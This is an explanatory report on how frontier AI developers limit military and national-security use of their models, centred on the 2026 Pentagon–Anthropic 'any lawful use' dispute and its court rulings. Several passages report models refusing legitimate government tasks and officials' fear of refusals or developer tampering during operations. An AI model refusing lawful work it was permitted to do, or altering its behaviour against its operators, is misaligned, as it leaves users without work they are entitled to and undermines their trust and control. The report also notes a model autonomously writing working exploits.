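# What frontier AI developers publish about military and national-security use of their models

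## What counts as a published position on military use

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Several of them once banned military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026 they changed course, a reversal that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers, follows company by company. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. (Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War, under an executive order that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites.)

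As they took on this work, most of the companies also stated what armed forces and intelligence agencies may do with their models. A company's published position consists of its usage policy (the public rules for customers), its principles, its blog posts and executives' letters, and any parts of its contracts it has released. Reading only one of these documents can be misleading, because a contract can allow what the usage policy forbids.

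### What armed forces do with language models

Much of the work in a military headquarters is reading, sorting and writing documents, and a language model can do a lot of it quickly. A source familiar with the military capabilities of Claude, Anthropic's model, told CBS News that its main task is sifting through large numbers of intelligence reports. Solomon's *Regulating LLMs in Warfare* lists planning, logistics, cyber operations and information activities as further uses.

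Some models run inside larger programs that the military calls decision support systems. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how this software combines sensor readings, imagery, intelligence reports, supply data and chat messages in one continuously updated store, then uses it to generate what a particular user needs. An artillery officer, for example, gets the likely threats, their priority and the units best placed to fire on them. Once someone has decided, the software automates some of the follow-up, such as sending a correctly formatted order to the unit. The best-known American example is Maven Smart System. In 2022, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licences. Claude ran inside Maven through the software company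 Palantir, according to Washington Post reporting cited by the Future of Life Institute.

In cyber operations, a model can do more of the job by itself. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute notes that the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, has been using a preview version.

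People argue most about targeting support. Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* reports second-hand that an anonymous defence official described staff giving a generative model a list of potential targets and asking it to analyse them. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The difficulty is that both accounts can be true, since an officer may approve every strike and still depend on a machine for the order of the list. In Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, questioned whether such flawed systems can succeed in any military setting.

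### The layers that can limit use

Seven kinds of restriction can limit what a government user does with a model. They differ in who writes them and how much of them outsiders can read.

| Layer | Who sets it | Normally public? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law and military directives | Legislatures, presidents, defence departments | Mostly, though not classified orders or internal legal opinions |
| Usage policy | The developer | Yes |
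| Government exceptions | The developer, for particular agencies | Sometimes the fact of them, seldom the full terms |
| Contract | The developer and the agency | No, apart from extracts that a party chooses to release |
| The model's trained behaviour | The developer | In outline |
| Safety stack (filters and monitoring around the model) | The developer | In outline |
| Reseller's terms | Palantir, a cloud provider or another middleman | Standard terms usually, negotiated terms not |

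The law applies whether or not a company agrees with it. Where a contract allows "any lawful use", the term the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed in early 2026, the law is also the only limit on use that the two sides have agreed to. That limit can change. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum known as NSPM-11, which told the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Officials also have some room to interpret the law. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, gives the Bush administration's torture memos as an example of how far such interpretation can go.

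A usage policy is the easiest kind of published position to find and perhaps the easiest to read too much into. Meta's policy bars "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", but since November 2024 Meta has made an exception for US agencies and defence contractors to use its Llama models, which it later extended to allied governments. Anthropic keeps a public page on exceptions to its own policy. Contracts are harder to see. OpenAI has released some of the language from its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, which is more than most companies do, but readers cannot tell from an extract how the surrounding clauses qualify the published ones.

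Trained behaviour means what the model itself will and won't do when someone asks. A developer can train this differently for different customers. Anthropic's Claude Gov models, launched in June 2025 for US national security agencies, "refuse less" when they handle classified material, so the refusals ordinary users get are poor evidence of what an intelligence analyst would get. Kiplinger's *Warfare Revolution* describes a Pentagon concern that a model's built-in guardrails will make it refuse an urgent command even when the command is lawful. The safety stack sits outside the model and consists of classifiers that catch forbidden requests, monitoring of use, and control over where the model runs. OpenAI cites its safety stack, cloud-only deployment, the contract and existing law as reasons to believe that its Pentagon deal will not put its models in charge of autonomous weapons.

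Agencies can also get a model through an intermediary. Anthropic first brought Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024 through Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which hosted the model inside Palantir's platform. In such an arrangement, the agency may have no contract with the developer. The developer's rules bind the agency only so far as the reseller passes them on, and outsiders can rarely check whether the reseller has done so.

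### Directive 3000.09

The most relevant public military rule here is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, because some companies have borrowed its language. The department first issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", a phrase the directive's glossary does not define.

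Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that since 1974 the Pentagon has separately reviewed whether each new weapon could be used lawfully, and that testing what a weapon can do is a third process.

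The directive is not a ban on killer robots, though people sometimes describe it as one. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. It is also narrower than its title suggests, because it excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system. It does not bind the CIA, an omission that Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic criticised in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. It probably also excludes a language model that helps a headquarters rank targets, so long as a person still selects the target. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials should read the definition as covering any software that can select and engage targets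 by itself, as well as the drone or missile that the software commands.

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5, 2026 to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Whether the department met the deadline is unclear. The 2023 text was in force when Anthropic and OpenAI set out their positions in February 2026.

### What classified networks and open weights change

The Pentagon grades cloud systems by Impact Level. Level 5 holds sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 holds classified information. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI, Google and other companies to run frontier models at Levels 6 and 7 "for lawful operational use". A developer's written restrictions can all still apply on a classified network, but it is harder to tell whether anyone is keeping to them. Journalists and researchers cannot see the use, and the developer's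 own staff may see little of it without clearances and the agency's cooperation. For example, interviewers asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike during the US campaign against Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use had not crossed Anthropic's lines because a human made the final decision.

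The developer gives up more control with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run them on their own machines. Meta presents this as an advantage for national security work, saying that an agency can train the model further on classified data and run it on a device in the field without sending anything through a third party. The developer cannot monitor requests to a model run this way, and the extra training can undo refusals that the developer built in. The licence still formally applies, but the developer would have to learn of a breach from somebody else before enforcing it.

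### Clear principles and graded scrutiny

Published positions differ most in whether an outsider can use them to work out an answer. A company states a clear principle when it names a use, defines the terms at the edges of that use, and commits itself to a consequence. An invented sentence of this kind would run:

*"No customer may use our models to choose a person or object for attack unless a human operator has approved that specific target, and we will end the access of any customer who does so."*

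The rule applies even to cases the company's lawyers may never have considered. For example, if an armed drone boat used the model to pick among the ships it found in a patrol area, the customer would be breaking the rule and would lose access.

Graded scrutiny works by degrees. The company forbids little outright and promises more concern, or more review, as the risk of a use rises. Again an invented sentence:

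*"We apply additional review to defence and intelligence applications in proportion to their potential for harm."*

Under a policy with graded rules, the company would review the drone boat case, and nobody outside the company could predict the outcome, which might be a refusal. Such a company could be stricter in practice than one with clear rules, but its customers, its employees and the public would have to take that on trust.

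There are honest reasons to prefer degrees. Nobody can list every military use in advance, and a broad ban on "military use" would cover translating a truck manual as well as selecting a target. Shoker is less charitable about how companies use this latitude. She says their military usage policies are vague and change often, which preserves "optionality" for the leadership. These explanations could both be true, but neither helps an outsider tell whether a company would allow the drone boat.

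Many real statements fall in between, naming a use without defining its limits. Shoker's example is a Pentagon trial of drone swarms that used OpenAI's open-weight models. In February 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that this use would have to comply with the company's usage policy. According to Shoker, the model's role was to turn spoken commands into digital ones. The trial appears to breach the policy if helping to build a weapon includes supplying part of the system that directs it, but appears to comply if one judges the model separately from that system. OpenAI's statement was consistent with both readings, so the public could learn almost nothing from it about whether the trial could go ahead.

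### Why frontier safety frameworks do not fill the gap

Most large developers also publish a frontier safety framework, a plan for handling severe risks from their most capable models. These frameworks are often long and fairly precise, but they generally don't set rules for military customers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Typically, the company sets capability thresholds, tests each model against them, and adds safeguards or tighter security when a model gets close to one. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

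The frameworks assess the model itself. The threats METR found most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Its list of what each policy covers has no entry for battlefield targeting, a government's surveillance of its own people, or autonomous weapons. One of Anthropic's higher thresholds concerns substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme, but it covers the state as a threat and doesn't set out what a state may do as a customer. NVIDIA's policy comes nearest to an exception, since it also considers a model's intended use and level of autonomy. Some companies have revised their frameworks since METR's comparison in December 2025, and the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause.

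A model can therefore pass every test in its developer's framework and still be used to sort intelligence reports into a target list, because that job needs none of the capabilities the framework tests for. The mismatch is even clearer in cyber operations. A framework that covers cyberattacks gives Anthropic reason to keep a model like Mythos away from criminals, but the usage policy, its exceptions and the contract determine whether the National Security Agency may use the same model to break into a foreign ministry's network.

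## The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" and its dispute with Anthropic

The US government holds that developers should not set limits of this kind at all. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the Pentagon's leaders a memorandum on AI strategy. It was one of three that day, and Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's note to defence contractors, treats them as a single plan. The strategy opens with the aim of "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). In a later subsection, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services, as Judge Rita Lin recounts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

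### The government's case

The case for the Pentagon's demand starts with democratic authority over the military. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the law, and officers answer to both. Hegseth wrote in February 2026 that the future of the armed forces was for the president and the public to decide, "not unelected tech executives". He wanted access to Anthropic's models "for every LAWFUL purpose", so statutes, courts and the department's own directives would still apply. A company that finds those limits too weak could lobby to change them, like anyone else.

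Somebody has to interpret an exclusion in a contract. Suppose a commander wants to use a model on data in a way that might count as "mass surveillance". If the company decides whether it does, the military has to wait for a private firm's lawyers before acting. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had proposed something close to this. In a court declaration filed after Anthropic sued, he said its leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their red lines. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. Still, the arrangement Michael described is the closest thing in the public record to the "veto power" Hegseth complained of.

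Commanders also need reliable tools. Hegseth said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruling in the government's favor, Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. In the known example, though, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude in 2025, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to get the refused tasks done.

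Officials worry about deliberate changes to the software as well as refusals. Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, told a court that Anthropic might not only object but "manipulate the software" so that it stopped working as the department expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Thayer (2026) makes a milder version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank whose senior fellow backed the government in court. Thayer writes that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that the military cannot be sure what it has bought if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

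In a public statement on February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic refused only two uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans, because it said the law had not caught up, and lethal autonomous warfare, because it said Claude was not reliable enough. The two sides disagree over whether a seller that rules out a use before signing has taken a decision away from the military or only declined to help with it.

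### From the 2025 award to the ultimatum

Anthropic's limits predated the dispute. The company was one of the four that won awards of up to $200 million in July 2025, and its award was a two-year agreement to build AI into the department's work. Its usage policy for Pentagon work already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and contained the two exclusions. While those terms were in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Judge Lin found no sign that officials had seen the restrictions as a security risk before 2026.

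The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two of the restrictions. Hegseth's January memorandum later extended the demand to every AI supplier.

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports in the court record link Claude to the operation and describe Anthropic raising concerns about its role with Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's summary of the appeals ruling. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's question about a sensitive operation had "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic called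 the episode a misunderstanding.

Katsas described the episode as a dispute over whether Anthropic's exclusions barred the operation. But Michael wrote in his own memorandum that the existing contract terms "clearly permitted" the use the executive had questioned, which makes that reading harder to sustain. He named nothing Anthropic had done to stop it, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. The episode is decent evidence that someone at Anthropic asked an unwelcome question, but it does little to show that the exclusions interfered with a mission.

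On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and other federal agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

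Judge Lin pointed out that these two threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. The threats are consistent as bargaining if the Pentagon wanted either an unrestricted Claude or no Claude, but then the designation was a bargaining tool before anyone had assessed the risk. Amodei answered on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's demand.

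### The designation and the removal order

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He wrote that the United States would never let a "WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours.

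The paperwork came afterwards, with Michael's four-page risk memorandum dated March 2 and Hegseth's formal determination signed on March 3. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On March 5 (March 6 according to the D.C. Circuit), the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The order also required officials to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts, which made it a procurement rule for the defence industry.

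Michael wrote that Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable" business negotiation to an "unacceptable national security threat". He listed four things that had raised the risk: terms of service stricter than the law, the approval role he believed Anthropic wanted, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the question about active operations. Some of these complaints concern the contract and others concern Anthropic's public statements, and the courts later disagreed about which kind had mattered.

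The Pentagon relied on two statutes that define supply chain risk differently. Under section 3252 of Title 10, the risk is that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny, disrupt or manipulate what it does. Both require the agency to conclude that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the 2018 act, so on March 9 Anthropic filed two cases, one there and one in California.

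### What the courts decided

The cases have produced four main rulings, two for each side.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result | Main legal grounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 26 | Northern District of California | Blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation for the time being | Probable violations of free speech, due process and the statute's safeguards |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act | Financial harm to one company mattered less than court interference in wartime procurement |
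| August 27 | Northern District of California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims and set the section 3252 designation aside | First Amendment retaliation, no notice before the penalty, breach of section 3252, arbitrary decision |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 act, 2–1 | "Manipulate" requires no bad motive; notice after the fact was enough; the cause was a refused contract term |

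The early court orders leaned toward different sides. In March, Lin wrote in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that the department had "flouted" safeguards that Congress required. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, in April the D.C. Circuit weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchases during an active conflict.

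By August, the government had narrowed its technical argument. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it cannot see the department's prompts or access, alter or shut down a model the department has deployed. To change the model, it would have to train a new one, which the department would test before approving. The government then argued that a new version might contain hidden faults, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. In Judge Lin's view, the government's only remaining claim was that the department could not trust Anthropic, and much of that distrust came from the company's public criticism. However, she rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim and ruled for the agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

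The D.C. Circuit found the remaining risk sufficient. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does shape what Claude will and won't do, because it trains its values into each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but found motives irrelevant under the 2018 act. He also excused the lack of advance notice. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, and Hegseth had considered and denied the company's request for reconsideration by June 3, so the court thought an earlier hearing would have changed nothing.

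Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the neighbouring terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. On that reading, it does not cover a contractor openly enforcing the restrictions in its contract. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words indicate the threats it had in mind.

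The two courts can both be right about the statutes, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of section 3252. They conflict on free speech because they drew opposite conclusions from the same few months. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI limits since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it an award in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026. The department acted only once Anthropic refused the contract term, according to the passages in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin replied, in effect, that the restrictions were just as old as the advocacy. Officials had accepted them for two years and raised the idea of a designation only after newspapers reported the dispute.

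The order of events can't settle whether Anthropic was punished for its refusal or its criticism, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both the final refusal and the sharpest public criticism, and the punishment came the next day. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, and it lists both the contract terms and the press statements as factors that raised the risk. If the motives were mixed, much depends on who has to prove what. Lin asked whether speech was a substantial motive and then required the government to show that it would have acted the same way without the speech. The D.C. majority saw no causal connection to the company's advocacy, a conclusion that is hard to draw from a risk assessment that cites the press statements.

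The designation under the 2018 act therefore stands, and Claude remains outside the Pentagon's supply chain. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20 the petition was still pending and no settlement had become public. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

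The 180 days Hegseth had allowed for the removal ended at the start of September. On September 11, the department was still preparing to move the last of its classified work off Claude by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. By then, officials were deploying other companies' frontier models, tuned for military use.

### The May 2026 agreements

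Work on those replacements had begun by the spring. On May 1, 2026, while both lawsuits were under way, the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI, Google and other companies to run their models on classified networks "for lawful operational use".

The announcement's wording is close to that of Hegseth's January memorandum, but outsiders cannot tell from it what each company conceded. A contract can permit lawful operational use in one clause and keep a company's own limits in another. OpenAI has released parts of its February contract that limit surveillance and weapons uses, and Google's agreement has its own terms. The announcement gives the parties, the networks and a general purpose, but it does not show whether any of those limits would bind the department in a case where the law did not.

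The agreements support one part of the government's case, because they show that "lawful use" language did not drive the industry away. Several leading developers were willing to supply classified networks on terms the Pentagon accepted. It is less clear how freely they agreed. They had all just watched the department try to shut a competitor out of the defence market for refusing, so a company might have signed without thinking the term reasonable. Some of their own staff sided with Anthropic, including OpenAI and Google employees who filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit in a personal capacity.

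### Whether the Pentagon needed a designation

Nobody in the litigation argued that the Pentagon had to keep buying Claude. Lin's March injunction left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. Ending the contract could have satisfied the principle that elected officials should direct the military, so the designation needs further justification.

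The government's best answer is that cancelling one agreement would not have removed Claude from the products that other companies had built with it for the department. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay of examining each contractor's uses. The delay is a serious practical concern, since a large weapons programme can involve many layers of subcontractors.

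Even so, the department seems to have had narrower ways to achieve its aim. In the California case, the Justice Department said that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude on work for other customers, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The lawyers said the Pentagon could forbid that as well, but by a direction separate from the designation. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists these statements. If officials can direct contractors without calling a supplier a security risk, they needed to explain why such directions would not be enough. Judge Lin found that neither Michael's memorandum nor anything else in the record before her discussed what less intrusive measures they had considered.

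The lawyers' version is also far narrower than Hegseth's post, which purported to ban all commercial activity between Anthropic and anyone who does business with the military. In response to the post, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

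Critics of the September ruling expect it to affect companies well beyond Anthropic. Henderson warned that the next supplier would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and "being designated a national security threat". Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials told the court the decision will "threaten all defense contractors". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly complains that contractors can no longer tell what conduct might count as a supply chain risk, though CCIA is a trade group for technology companies, which have an obvious interest in the matter.

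Katsas replied that the Pentagon punished no speech and only enforced a contract term it thought essential. By that reasoning, a developer can publish an essay against autonomous weapons and stay in the supply chain, but the department may have grounds to exclude it if it writes the same limit into a Pentagon contract and won't remove it. A later court could confine the ruling to its facts, since the majority also relied on Claude's past refusals and the doubts over the overseas operation. Until one does, a company that wants its published exclusions to bind the military takes a commercial risk that a company with vaguer principles can avoid.

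The government's conduct after March is perhaps the strongest evidence against the finding that Anthropic was dangerous. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would deploy its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later gave government partners access. On April 17 Amodei held what the company called productive talks with senior White House officials about working together on Mythos. According to news reports from about that time, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was deploying the model. Officials may have judged that its value in cybersecurity was worth the risk, or that it was less likely to refuse an order there than in targeting. The government offered Judge Lin no evidence for either explanation. It also did not explain why a signals-intelligence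 agency would take on a new model from a supplier that the Pentagon suspected of being willing to sabotage its software.

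## Anthropic: two named exclusions and private exceptions

Anthropic had been supplying models to intelligence agencies for almost two years when the National Security Agency adopted Mythos. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were available to the US intelligence community through Amazon Web Services. It had also written "a set of contractual exceptions" to its usage policy that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it. All its other restrictions stayed in place, including those on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons.

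By February 2026 the work had grown considerably. In a statement on February 26, Dario Amodei wrote that the Pentagon and other security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. He considered it existentially important for democracies to defend themselves with AI, and wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. So Anthropic wants military customers and has worked hard to get them, even though it excludes two uses.

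### Claude Gov and the scope of the constitution

The Claude Gov models of June 2025 were a large part of that growth. PPC Land's *Anthropic sues US government over Claude ban and supply chain label*, which summarises the company's court complaint, describes them as stronger in critical languages and able to do sophisticated cybersecurity analysis. They also refuse less often, both when given classified documents and when asked about military operations and threat analysis. This is probably because a model trained for the public has reason to be cautious when a stranger pastes in a document marked secret, but the same caution hinders an analyst with a clearance.

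The contract determines what the agency may do, so training a model to refuse less often does not give the agency permission to do more. But the less the model refuses, the more depends on the contract and on whoever enforces it.

Anthropic also publishes a constitution for Claude, dated January 2026, that describes the character and values it wants its training to produce. Anthropic says the constitution covers only its mainline, general-access models and that some models trained for specialised uses don't fully fit it. The constitution does not mention Claude Gov, but the models Anthropic built for national security agencies are not general-access, so it may not cover them.

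In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even Anthropic itself, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. A government model with that disposition would be a check on abusive surveillance and use of force at home that didn't depend on a contract. It would also worry Pentagon officials, who fear refusals at the wrong moment. Anthropic may well train Claude Gov on much the same values, but an outsider cannot tell from the constitution which of them carry over.

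### Why Anthropic refuses the two uses

Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for the two exclusions. He rejected mass domestic surveillance on principle, as "incompatible with democratic values", while supporting lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work. He argued that the government can already legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, and combining millions of them by hand would take more analysts than any agency has, but a powerful AI model can combine them automatically into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. He wrote that if such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI.

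A better model would not weaken this objection and would probably strengthen it, since the danger Amodei described comes from the model doing the job well. A change in the law would make more difference, because if Congress stopped agencies from buying such records without a warrant, a promise to obey the law would rule out much of what Anthropic now has to exclude by contract.

His objection to fully autonomous weapons is mostly about the present state of the technology. He defined them as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy", and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to national defence. But he wrote that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons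 would need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

This limit could therefore lapse, and Anthropic has set no public test for when it would. Amodei gave no error rate, named no evaluation, and did not say who would judge whether the guardrails were good enough. Anthropic could later support autonomous weapons without contradicting the February statement. Its opposition may therefore be only temporary, unlike that of people who believe a machine should never decide to kill a person.

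Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its California lawsuit against the designation, adds that the company has never tested Claude for either use. A supplier that has not tested a product for a lethal job has a good reason not to sell it for that job, and an even better one if it already knows the product makes unpredictable mistakes elsewhere. This is true even though the Pentagon could fairly answer that testing is how one finds out whether a weapon is reliable, and that it has its own testing procedures.

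The wording of the exclusions also varies. On February 26 Amodei wrote of "mass domestic surveillance". The next day, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) referred to "mass domestic surveillance of Americans", which it called a violation of fundamental rights. The complaint refers to "surveillance of Americans en masse". The first wording covers a Brazilian student living in Ohio, but the other two may not. None of the three specifies how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass", and none protects people outside the United States.

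The weapons exclusion depends heavily on the word "entirely". If a person approves each target, the weapon is not fully autonomous by Amodei's definition, even if that person has only a few seconds and little information besides the model's recommendation. When interviewers later asked him about a deadly strike in Iran, he pointed to a human's final decision.

### What the public usage policy forbids

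A reader who knew only about the two exclusions would be surprised by the rules for everyone else. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026. It applies to anyone who submits inputs to Claude, including customers who get it through a cloud provider or an authorised reseller. Among much else, it forbids them to:

- design, produce, modify or test weapons
- develop or operate software for using weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement"
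- put weapons on drones, vehicles or other unmanned platforms
- track people without their consent through their location, biometrics, communications or associations
- make or suggest decisions about whom the police should investigate, arrest or charge
- pick out content for a government to censor
- find or exploit flaws in a computer system without its owner's authorisation

The list also includes "battlefield management," oddly placed alongside facial recognition and predictive policing as an example of tracking people without consent. Anthropic does not define the term. Soldiers normally use terms like this for systems that show commanders where friendly and enemy forces are and help direct the fighting. If Anthropic means the same, the term fairly describes much of what is done by Maven Smart System, which Claude ran inside.

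The November version is the fifth since September 2023, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic can now act when it suspects a violation, whereas before it had to learn of one. It also added that no industry is barred as such, so a missile manufacturer may use Claude for payroll but not for missile guidance. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for software teams, that the weapons ban now expressly covers software and components such as fire control, and that the surveillance ban covers the analysis of stored data as well as live tracking. The surveillance ban's scope bears on Amodei's worry, since purchased location records are stored data.

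Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of these changes as clarifications of existing rules, prompted partly by misuse the company had seen in weapons development and surveillance, rather than as a response to the Pentagon. A year earlier, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) also reworded the limits on law enforcement and surveillance, but the company said this did not change what they allowed.

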